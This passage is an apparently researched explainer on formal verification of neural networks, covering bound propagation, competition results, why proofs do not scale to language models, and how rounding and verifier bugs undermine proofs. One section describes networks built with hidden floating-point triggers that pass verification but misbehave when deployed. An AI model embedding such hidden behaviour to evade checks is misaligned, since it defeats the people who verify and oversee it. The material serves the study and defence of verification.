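That faster method is linear bound propagation, and the calculation that gave y ≤ x1 + 2 is a small example of it. The verifier works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces every unstable ReLU unit with a straight line above or below its graph, until only a weighted sum of the inputs remains. The largest value of this sum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range. The procedure only multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly and for many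 cases at once.

The verifier can choose some of the lines. An upper bound on h1 - h2, for example, needs a line below the graph of h2. Any line a·z works if a is between 0 and 1, and the bound becomes

h1 - h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 - a·(x1 - x2)

With a = 1 the right-hand side can reach 3. With a = 1/2 it simplifies to 1 + x2, which is at most 2, and the network reaches 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for slopes like a. *Fast and Complete* introduced the use of gradients to improve these slopes step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

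The β concerns what happens after a split. Suppose that in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 some quantity is at most 2·x1 + x2. Over the whole square this bound is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, but that input does not belong to the case. For the inputs that do belong, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged, provided β is not negative. The new bound is therefore still valid. With β = 1 it is

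2·x1 + x2 - (x1 + x2) = x1 ≤ 1

Earlier tools sent each case to a linear solver, because simple bound propagation could not make full use of the conditions that a split adds. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, replaced the solver with adjustable numbers like β. They report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster without loosening the bounds.

Other tools propagate shapes through the network from the inputs to the output. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that record how different units depend on the same inputs. For the small network, a standard zonotope relaxation also gives an upper bound of 3, so this approach needs splitting too.

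### Which methods are complete

On their own, interval arithmetic, the triangle relaxation and linear bound propagation are incomplete. They can return "unknown" no matter how long they run, because their bounds stay the same unless something splits the problem into subproblems.

Splitting on ReLU units makes a verifier complete because a network has a finite number of units. Once a case fixes the sign of every unit's input, the network is a linear function whose maximum the verifier can find exactly. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete. Mixed-integer programming is complete for the same reason, and so is α,β-CROWN on ReLU networks if it can keep splitting. These results assume exact arithmetic, but most tools round numbers to save time.

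Networks with smooth activation functions are harder to verify than ReLU networks, because no finite number of splits turns a curve into straight pieces. More splits tighten the bounds, but a property that is only just true may never be decided. Even for ReLU networks, a complete verifier with a time limit often returns "unknown". Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

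### The aircraft networks in 2017

Before Reluplex, specialised tools had verified only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
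| 1 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | all hold | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | all hold | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 | unfinished | |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 checks in about ten days of running time, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. Property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, took an average of 2.7 hours per proof and about 1.5 million splits in total. Those splits are a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10^90 combinations in each network. For every property, the average nesting depth of splits was at most 69 out of 300 units.

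The time a proof takes depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one input in 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01. When the values could change by up to 0.1, the proof for the same input and network took about four hours. Fewer units are stable in a larger region, so the verifier has to consider more cases.

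### The aircraft networks today

The 2026 competition had 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, including checks of the first four properties on all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newer tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Their results matched, with the property holding in 139 problems and failing in 47. The solved problems therefore include the checks that Reluplex had left unfinished.

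PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds to prove that the property holds in each of the first 45 problems. Judging by their number and order, these problems check property 1 on each of the 45 networks, a task that had taken Reluplex hours. α,β-CROWN took less than half a second to find a counterexample to each of the next five properties that proved false.

Some of this improvement comes from hardware. Both tools used a modern graphics processor, whereas Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program run on 2017 computers. But nnenum, from Stony Brook University, proved the same 45 properties in 1 to 78 seconds each without a graphics processor, although it ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Better algorithms must therefore account for much of the improvement.

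Two simpler entries show roughly how much each method contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bound propagation without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, which suggests that the other 85 need splitting or better bounds. Agate combined plain interval arithmetic with splitting the inputs, like the four strips above, and proved 85 of the 139. When there are only five inputs, crude bounds with many splits can prove many properties.

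Another entry, SobolBox, returned "holds" for 115 of the 139 without proving any of them. It samples a network's outputs, searches near the most extreme ones, and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. None of its results on the aircraft networks was wrong, so each received the same points as a result backed by a proof. A tool's score in such a competition is therefore evidence that it is usually right, but whether its "holds" is a proof depends on how the tool works.

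### What a counterexample is good for

Many tools print "SAT" when they find a counterexample and "UNSAT" when they prove that none exists. These labels can confuse newcomers because "SAT" (short for "satisfiable") means some input satisfies the negation of the property.

Engineers who find a counterexample must first decide whether the specification is wrong, as it was for property 2, or the network is wrong, as it was for property 8. If the network is wrong, they can add the counterexample to the training data and retrain the network. The retrained network needs a new proof, because changing the weights to correct one input may cause a violation for another input.

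A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. The input x1 = 0.3335 and x2 = 1 could be an isolated point or part of a large region. Some tools can distinguish these cases. For example, Ladner and colleagues mention that NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property if the network is small enough for an exact analysis.

Verifiers can also measure how much the outputs of two networks differ. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Amir, Maayan and colleagues trained several networks for the same task and used a verifier to check whether any input in a chosen region made the outputs of two of them differ by at least a given amount. They raised the amount if such an input existed and lowered it if none did, halving the remaining range each time. This gave them the largest disagreement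 for each pair over the whole region, including inputs unlike any in the training data. They then repeatedly discarded the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the rest.

The method assumes that networks tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. Amir and colleagues found that it selected networks that handled unfamiliar inputs well in tasks including balancing a pole on a cart and controlling internet traffic. The verifier proves only that the remaining networks agree to within some amount, and they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistake from the same data.

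### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the outputs stay the same for every input. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but it gives a verifier more triangles to handle.

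Certified training instead produces networks for which proofs are easier. In addition to reducing the network's error on each training example, as ordinary training does, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the outputs over a small box of inputs around the example and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. The bounds are formulas in the weights, so the usual training algorithms can improve them.

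The small network shows why this tends to reduce accuracy. Its output never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic gives 4, so certified training would penalise it for outputs it cannot produce. Computing 2·ReLU(x1) instead would avoid the penalty, because interval arithmetic then gives exactly 2. But this network ignores x2, so its answers will be worse if x2 contains useful information. In general, certified training discourages combinations of units whose effects partly cancel, even when they would help the network with its task.

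Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with a recent method, MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP combines the error from interval bounds with the error on altered images found by a search. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The allowed change is the most that any colour value may change, so 2/255 means two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds.

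| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

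Ordinary training routinely produces networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though the table does not include results for these same networks trained that way. Within the table, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from about 84% to 57% when the allowed change rises from 2/255 to 8/255. Few people would accept a classifier that is wrong about more than four photographs in ten in exchange for a proof that small changes to the input do not change many of its answers.

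The unfinished checks also make it difficult to tell which network is more robust. For changes of up to 2/255, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the standard one. If every unfinished check had proved robustness, though, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images.

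## Why such proofs do not reach large models

The aircraft networks have about 13,000 weights each, and the best verifiers now settle every check on them within two minutes. Language models in common use have billions of weights. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, provides the best evidence of verifiers' progress.

### The 2026 competition

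A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related networks and specifications. Its proposer sets a time limit for each check, and the limits for one benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with at most 24 GB of GPU memory. They scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many checks from dominating the overall score.

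Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, when the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks, according to Ladner and colleagues. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the checks (94%) and scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck came second, settling 92% of the checks, and PyRAT came third with 79%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program.

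The figure of 94% says little about large networks, because almost a third of the checks concern tiny classifiers of about 4,000 parameters (weights and added constants). The table shows the winner's results on those classifiers and on five benchmarks with larger networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Checks | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
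| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the competition. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units stable. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks, which round many of their internal values to 1 or -1.

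The two vision transformers are the most relevant to language models, because today's language models are also transformers. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 123 of 200 photographs, with colour values allowed to change by one step out of 255. The 200 exclude photographs that a simple method could prove robust and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so this result does not give the share for photographs in general.

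The tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200. With most of the counterexamples removed, the benchmark cannot be used to check whether ACT was right. On two other benchmarks, ACT lost points for ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

None of the 24 benchmarks contains a network that writes text. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as VGG-16 and nearly a million times as large as the vision transformers. Its parameters alone take 140 GB at two bytes each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard bound-propagation programs need all the weights and relaxation coefficients to fit on one processor. They adapted two techniques from training large models to spread these numbers over several processors.

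*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system that computes output bounds for networks as large as a VGG-16 with 13.6 million units. But bounds prove a property only if they are tight enough, and more memory doesn't make them tighter.

### Undecided units and growing errors

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases if the bounds leave its sign undecided. If 1% of the 13.6 million units in that VGG-16 were undecided, the number of combinations would have about 41,000 digits. Bounds also tend to get looser as a network gets deeper.

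The bounds from interval arithmetic can loosen quickly as a network gets deeper. Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1, one layer computes u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 - x2, and the next computes u + v and u - v. The results are 2·x1 and 2·x2, which lie between -2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives -4 to 4 because it treats u and v as unrelated. Each further pair of such layers doubles the ratio of the computed width to the true width, so after 20 layers the ranges are about a thousand times too wide.

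Linear bound propagation avoids this error by keeping formulas in x1 and x2, but it makes another at each undecided ReLU unit. If a unit's sum z lies between -2 and 2, the triangle allows an output of up to 1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If looser bounds from earlier layers put z between -4 and 4, the triangle allows an output of up to 2 at z = 0. Wider ranges also leave more units undecided, and the errors at those units widen the ranges in the next layer.

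Choosing different lines cannot remove this error, because the triangle is the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of a single ReLU unit. In the small network, y never exceeds 2, but the two triangles together allow values up to 3, so no method that relaxes each unit separately in this way can prove an upper bound below 3.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many seemingly different verifiers were variants of this one relaxation. They computed the best bounds it could give for a range of image classifiers. Even those bounds left open much of the gap between the input changes that verifiers could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit.

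The barrier does not apply to methods that split the problem into cases or add conditions linking several units. α,β-CROWN does both, but finding the extra conditions takes computation, and the number of cases can still grow very quickly.

Changing the network is another way to get tighter bounds. Albarghouthi describes a theorem that extends the universal approximation property to verification. In essence, some network can both closely approximate the desired function and have tight interval bounds. The known construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain, so it doesn't give a practical way to build such a network.

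### Attention and text

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the transformer uses to take a weighted average of the values.

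Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, whereas each multiplication in the small network involves a fixed weight. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between -1 and 1. At q = k = 0 their product is 0, but the tightest convex region for the product allows anything from -1 to 1 there. One split at the bend makes a ReLU unit exact, but for the product, each halving of q's range only halves the largest error, so no finite number of splits removes it.

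The number of products also grows quickly with the length of the text. If each token can draw on itself and all earlier tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 scores in every attention head (one of the copies of this mechanism in each layer). Each score is a sum of many products.

Softmax adds exponentials and a division. Transformers also usually rescale their internal values by amounts that depend on the input, which requires more division. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark instead rescale by amounts that are fixed after training, so they are easier to verify than ordinary transformers of the same size.

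The specification is also harder to write for text than for images. Changing every colour value in a photograph by one step leaves the picture looking the same, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) points out that even replacing words with synonyms can alter a model's predictions. Listing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens.

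The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way around this. Their proposers took two kinds of sentences, questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and requests for medical advice. They created variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another network then converted each variant into 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence, and the property is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

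α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these checks, but the proofs cover only the small classifier and not the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, in which case the proof does not apply to it. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 violations may not correspond to any text a user could type.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a complete formal definition of robustness for text as an open problem. The paper also reports that constraint solvers and bound-computing methods so far work only for small networks, but predicts that progress will make it possible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Faster computation would help verify those properties, but it would not provide a complete definition of robustness for text.

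### Why verification is NP-complete

Part of the difficulty would remain even with perfect engineering. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly given suitable evidence. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample itself. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

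The proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same idea to create a benchmark for the competition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one can build a suitable network as follows:

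1. Make each variable an input between 0 and 1.
2. For each clause, add a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b or not c" this is ReLU(c - a - b), which is 1 only when c = 1 and a = b = 0.
3. Let the output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these units. If all inputs are 0 or 1, then y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.
4. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, compute ReLU(a) - ReLU(2a - 1) for each variable a. This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the output y2 be the sum over all variables.

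The verifier searches for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The network has only one unit per clause and two per variable, so building it takes little time. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

This worst-case result means that any complete verifier will be slow on some networks (unless fast algorithms exist for all of NP), but not necessarily on the networks people actually train. Four tools solved all 100 problems in Manino's benchmark, which have up to 100 variables, although ordinary 3-SAT solvers also solve random problems of that size easily.

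In practice, loose bounds are a more immediate obstacle than NP-completeness. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 checks on image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easier to verify, though he deliberately included many checks that had already proved difficult. Engineers can also choose to build a network whose properties are easy to prove, even though verification is NP-complete in general.

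### An argument that alignment cannot be certified

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses two theorems to argue that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. An "aligned" system is one that scores high enough on some mathematically defined objective. The May revision of the March 2026 preprint claims that no certification procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once. A complete procedure certifies every aligned system, and a fast one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

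According to the theorem Agarwal calls the semantic barrier, a sound and complete procedure cannot be fast. For ReLU networks, Agarwal relies on the NP-completeness result. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models fall outside this second case because they have limited context and numerical precision. Only the NP-completeness result then applies to them.

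Agarwal extends that result to "any non-trivial alignment property", which is more than Katz and colleagues proved. Some properties that are non-trivial by Agarwal's definition are easy to verify. For example, running the network once is enough to check that "the output is not negative when every input is zero". A property that captured alignment would probably be hard to verify, but non-triviality alone does not prove that.

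The other theorem, the statistical barrier, is that a sound and fast procedure cannot be complete. A fast procedure can run a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite list of inputs there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that give the same outputs on the whole list. A sound procedure must then reject both. The network with the spike, for example, matched the safe network on all 40,401 tests.

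The proof applies only to procedures that learn about a system only by running it. Verifiers also read the weights. For example, the small network's output is the sum of two ReLU units, so it is never negative for any real numbers x1 and x2. This argument covers an unbounded set of inputs without any tests.

Agarwal's own example has the same problem. Its system has one parameter θ, outputs 1 when its input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05. A tester who can't read it needs only to try x = 0.05, because an output of 1 proves that θ is lower and an output of 0 leaves θ = 0.05 as the only aligned possibility. Agarwal's formula for how many aligned systems a tester must miss depends on setting the limit after the tester has chosen the inputs, but a real tester would know the limit in advance.

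Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units so that its output would be at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval arithmetic proved this for a region covering 49% of the square but not for the whole square. Agarwal presents the failure as confirming the statistical barrier, but the successful proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing alone could not do. The proof may have failed on the whole square because the bounds were too loose, which splitting the square into smaller regions often fixes when there are only two inputs, or because the network violates the property.

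The assumption about pairs of systems also requires an infinite set of inputs. If the set is finite, a list can include every input, and two systems that agree on that whole list are the same function and must get the same score. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 1,000 tokens of text accepts 10^5000 full-length texts. That number is finite, but nobody could test them all, so Agarwal is right about the limits of testing in practice.

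A more basic weakness in the conclusion that certification is impossible is that a developer needs to certify only one system, which doesn't require a procedure that can certify every aligned system. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary programs too, but Turing could still prove his factorial routine correct. Agarwal gives the example of sorting algorithms, which people can prove correct even though no procedure can decide whether any given program sorts. A developer could likewise design an AI system with a proof in mind. The larger obstacle, which both theorems assume away, is that nobody has defined alignment exactly enough to prove that a system has it.

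Agarwal describes three kinds of guarantee that remain possible:

- Exact verification of moderate-sized components, with no promise about how long it takes.
- Fast and sound proofs over a bounded set of inputs. Agarwal expects that making sure this set covers real use will be harder than the computation.
- Statistical guarantees that limit the probability of certifying a misaligned system. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to inputs, also gives guarantees with a stated probability.

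Agarwal also recommends that anyone making a safety claim state its specification, the inputs it covers and any allowed probability of error. This is good advice even if one rejects the theorems.

### Bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) appears to cover the largest language models for which researchers published formally sound safety results in 2025 and 2026. Its five models are openly available and have 4 to 70 billion parameters. For one fixed prompt at a time, the BEAVER program calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response meets a requirement. A separate program decides whether each complete response meets it, for example by searching for private information or checking code for security flaws.

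A language model does not directly produce a whole response. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER uses this to explore possible responses as a tree:

1. It starts with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. It picks the most probable response that it has not yet settled.
3. If the response is incomplete, it runs the model once and adds a branch for every possible next token. If the response is complete, it checks the requirement.
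4. It updates the bounds and returns to step 2.

Suppose that after some time, complete responses that meet the requirement have a total probability of 0.55, those that violate it total 0.25, and the remaining 0.20 is unsettled. The probability of meeting the requirement must then be between 0.55 and 0.75. If the operator requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky without settling the rest.

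BEAVER can handle such large models because it runs the model on particular texts instead of bounding a network over a range of inputs. This involves no triangles or undecided units, and a larger model only makes each run require more computation. BEAVER produces a proof about the model's whole distribution of responses to one prompt, so a prompt that differs by a single word needs a new calculation. The proof also depends on the program that checks responses, which can be another AI model, and on sampling tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives.

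Certifying that a prompt is safe can be much harder than certifying that it is risky. If a response has 100 tokens and the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely response has a probability of only about 0.00003. BEAVER would have to check a huge number of responses before its lower bound on the probability of a safe response reached 0.9. Some violations are much quicker to establish. Once a partial response contains a private address, for example, every continuation is a violation.

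The main results therefore concern risk. Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified risk in up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a random-sampling method did, with fewer runs of the model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also takes a fixed prompt and calculates a lower bound on the probability of harmful output. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe, but a low value does not show that it is safe.

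To draw conclusions about more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled from a collection of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same request and applied BEAVER to each sample. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for all five models and all three requirements they tested (avoiding privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language). This result is statistical and covers only that collection of instructions.

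## How a proof can fail to describe the running system

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function, but a robot runs a program that computes that function approximately. The verifier itself can also have bugs, and a proof can contain unchecked steps. Any of these can make a verdict of "holds" wrong for the system in use, even if the specification is right and the environment model is accurate.

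### Rounded arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so the next number it can store after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore leaves it unchanged, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(2^53 + 1) - 2^53 = 0

(2^53 - 2^53) + 1 = 1

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this sum to explain why a network running on a computer differs from the function a verifier analyses. A unit may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. If a processor splits the sum into parallel parts, the order can change from one run to the next.

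The differences are normally tiny, so they matter most when a property is only just true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove local robustness around it.
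2. They had MIPVerify find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the resulting image, always staying within the permitted region, until the software that actually ran the network misclassified it.

They tried this on 64 images with five common ways of computing the network's layers, and it succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. With the fastest method, which also rounds the most, it succeeded on half of the images. Each time it succeeded, MIPVerify had returned "holds" but the running network broke the property. All the proofs concerned darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images.

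Loose bounds can give some accidental protection. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the darkened versions, because its bounds were too loose to prove a property that was only just true. But they then designed a network for which CROWN wrongly returned "holds", and found misclassified inputs with all five ways of running the network.

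### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Someone who chooses the weights can make rounding matter much more. Suppose a supplier adds a hidden part to the small network that sets a robot's speed:

d = 2^24 + 1 - 2^24

speed = y + 3·(1 - d)

In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the speed equals y, which never exceeds 2. The 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so a 32-bit processor that adds from left to right gets d = 0. The speed is then y + 3, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 for every input. A proof about the exact function would be correct, and tests on a 64-bit computer would pass.

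Szász and colleagues used this principle to build five networks from a handwritten-digit classifier. Some detect the precision of the arithmetic, and others detect the order of addition. The classifier is right on 98.11% of test images normally and on 0.11% when the hidden part is active. One of the networks, run with the same software on the same graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them ten at a time.

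They then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour, both in the networks that detect precision and in a network that responds only to a few unusual orders of addition, though none of the eight environments they tried triggered that last network.

Many of these verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, for example by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting range contains the exact result, but another computer that adds in a different order may get a result outside that range. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed.

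Jia and Rinard warn that proving slightly more than necessary, such as robustness to changes of 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough, doesn't guarantee that the deployed network is robust, because a network can amplify its own rounding errors. They add that a supplier could hide the large constants needed for this amplification by spreading them over several layers with modest weights. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

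A verifier can be practically sound if the deployed network always adds in the same order and the verifier follows the network's order of addition and rounding rules. The proof then applies only to that setup, and a new graphics processor or a software update could invalidate it. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding each result to the nearest step removes the errors. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

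### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can wrongly return "holds" on a hard problem without anyone noticing. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou returned "holds" for every problem in a set on vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

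Zhou and colleagues respond by creating problems with known counterexamples. They choose a random input and a nearby point, then train a network to get that point slightly wrong while resisting every attack that a standard search can find. They then attack the network much harder and keep only the counterexamples that stay hidden. The final collection has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. In two networks they measured, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classifies correctly, so these networks resemble the one with the spike.

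A verifier that returns "holds" for a problem with a hidden counterexample must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both made this error on two networks that contain average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. On the network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools were wrong about all nine when they split on units. Both relied on the same library, which treated each patch as starting where the previous one ends. This was incorrect for these networks, but the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

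This bug also shows that comparing tools can miss errors. Two verifiers returned the same wrong result because they shared code, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single result.

The 2023 version of Marabou was wrong about all ten hidden counterexamples in one network and 19 of 20 in two vision transformers, and its developers could only guess why. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither supported the vision transformers.

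The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, even though the original had exposed a bug in the team's own tool. Kaulen and colleagues state that every problem in the 2025 version has a counterexample. A team that knows this can avoid a penalty by never returning "holds" on these problems, so a clean record is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The original collection includes ordinary problems to prevent this.

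### Problems with a known proof

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, mostly do the reverse and build networks for which the property is known to hold. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of units that differ only in an added constant, as in

ReLU(s + 0.5) - ReLU(s)

This is never negative, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. But if s lies between -1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately and gives a lower bound of -1. Adding more pairs makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer.

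Another construction starts with a layer whose output is constant over the whole permitted region. The rest of the network can then be any size, because its output is constant too. One can also calculate the smallest input change that alters a network's answer, then pose the verification problem for a slightly smaller change, such as one 0.999 times as large.

The table shows how five verifiers did on 225 problems, with a limit of ten minutes for each:

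| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly "violated" | Unfinished | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong "violated" results to numerical tolerances, the small errors a tool ignores when it compares numbers. If the specification allows changes of up to 0.0999 and a change of 0.1 alters the network's answer, a tool with a loose tolerance may accept a counterexample that lies just outside the permitted region or doesn't quite change the answer.

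Some of the 225 labels are less certain than the paper's title suggests. For 31 problems, an optimisation program calculated the exact limits, and such programs usually round too. For another 22, Troxell and colleagues relied on testing rather than proof. They searched for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if they found none.

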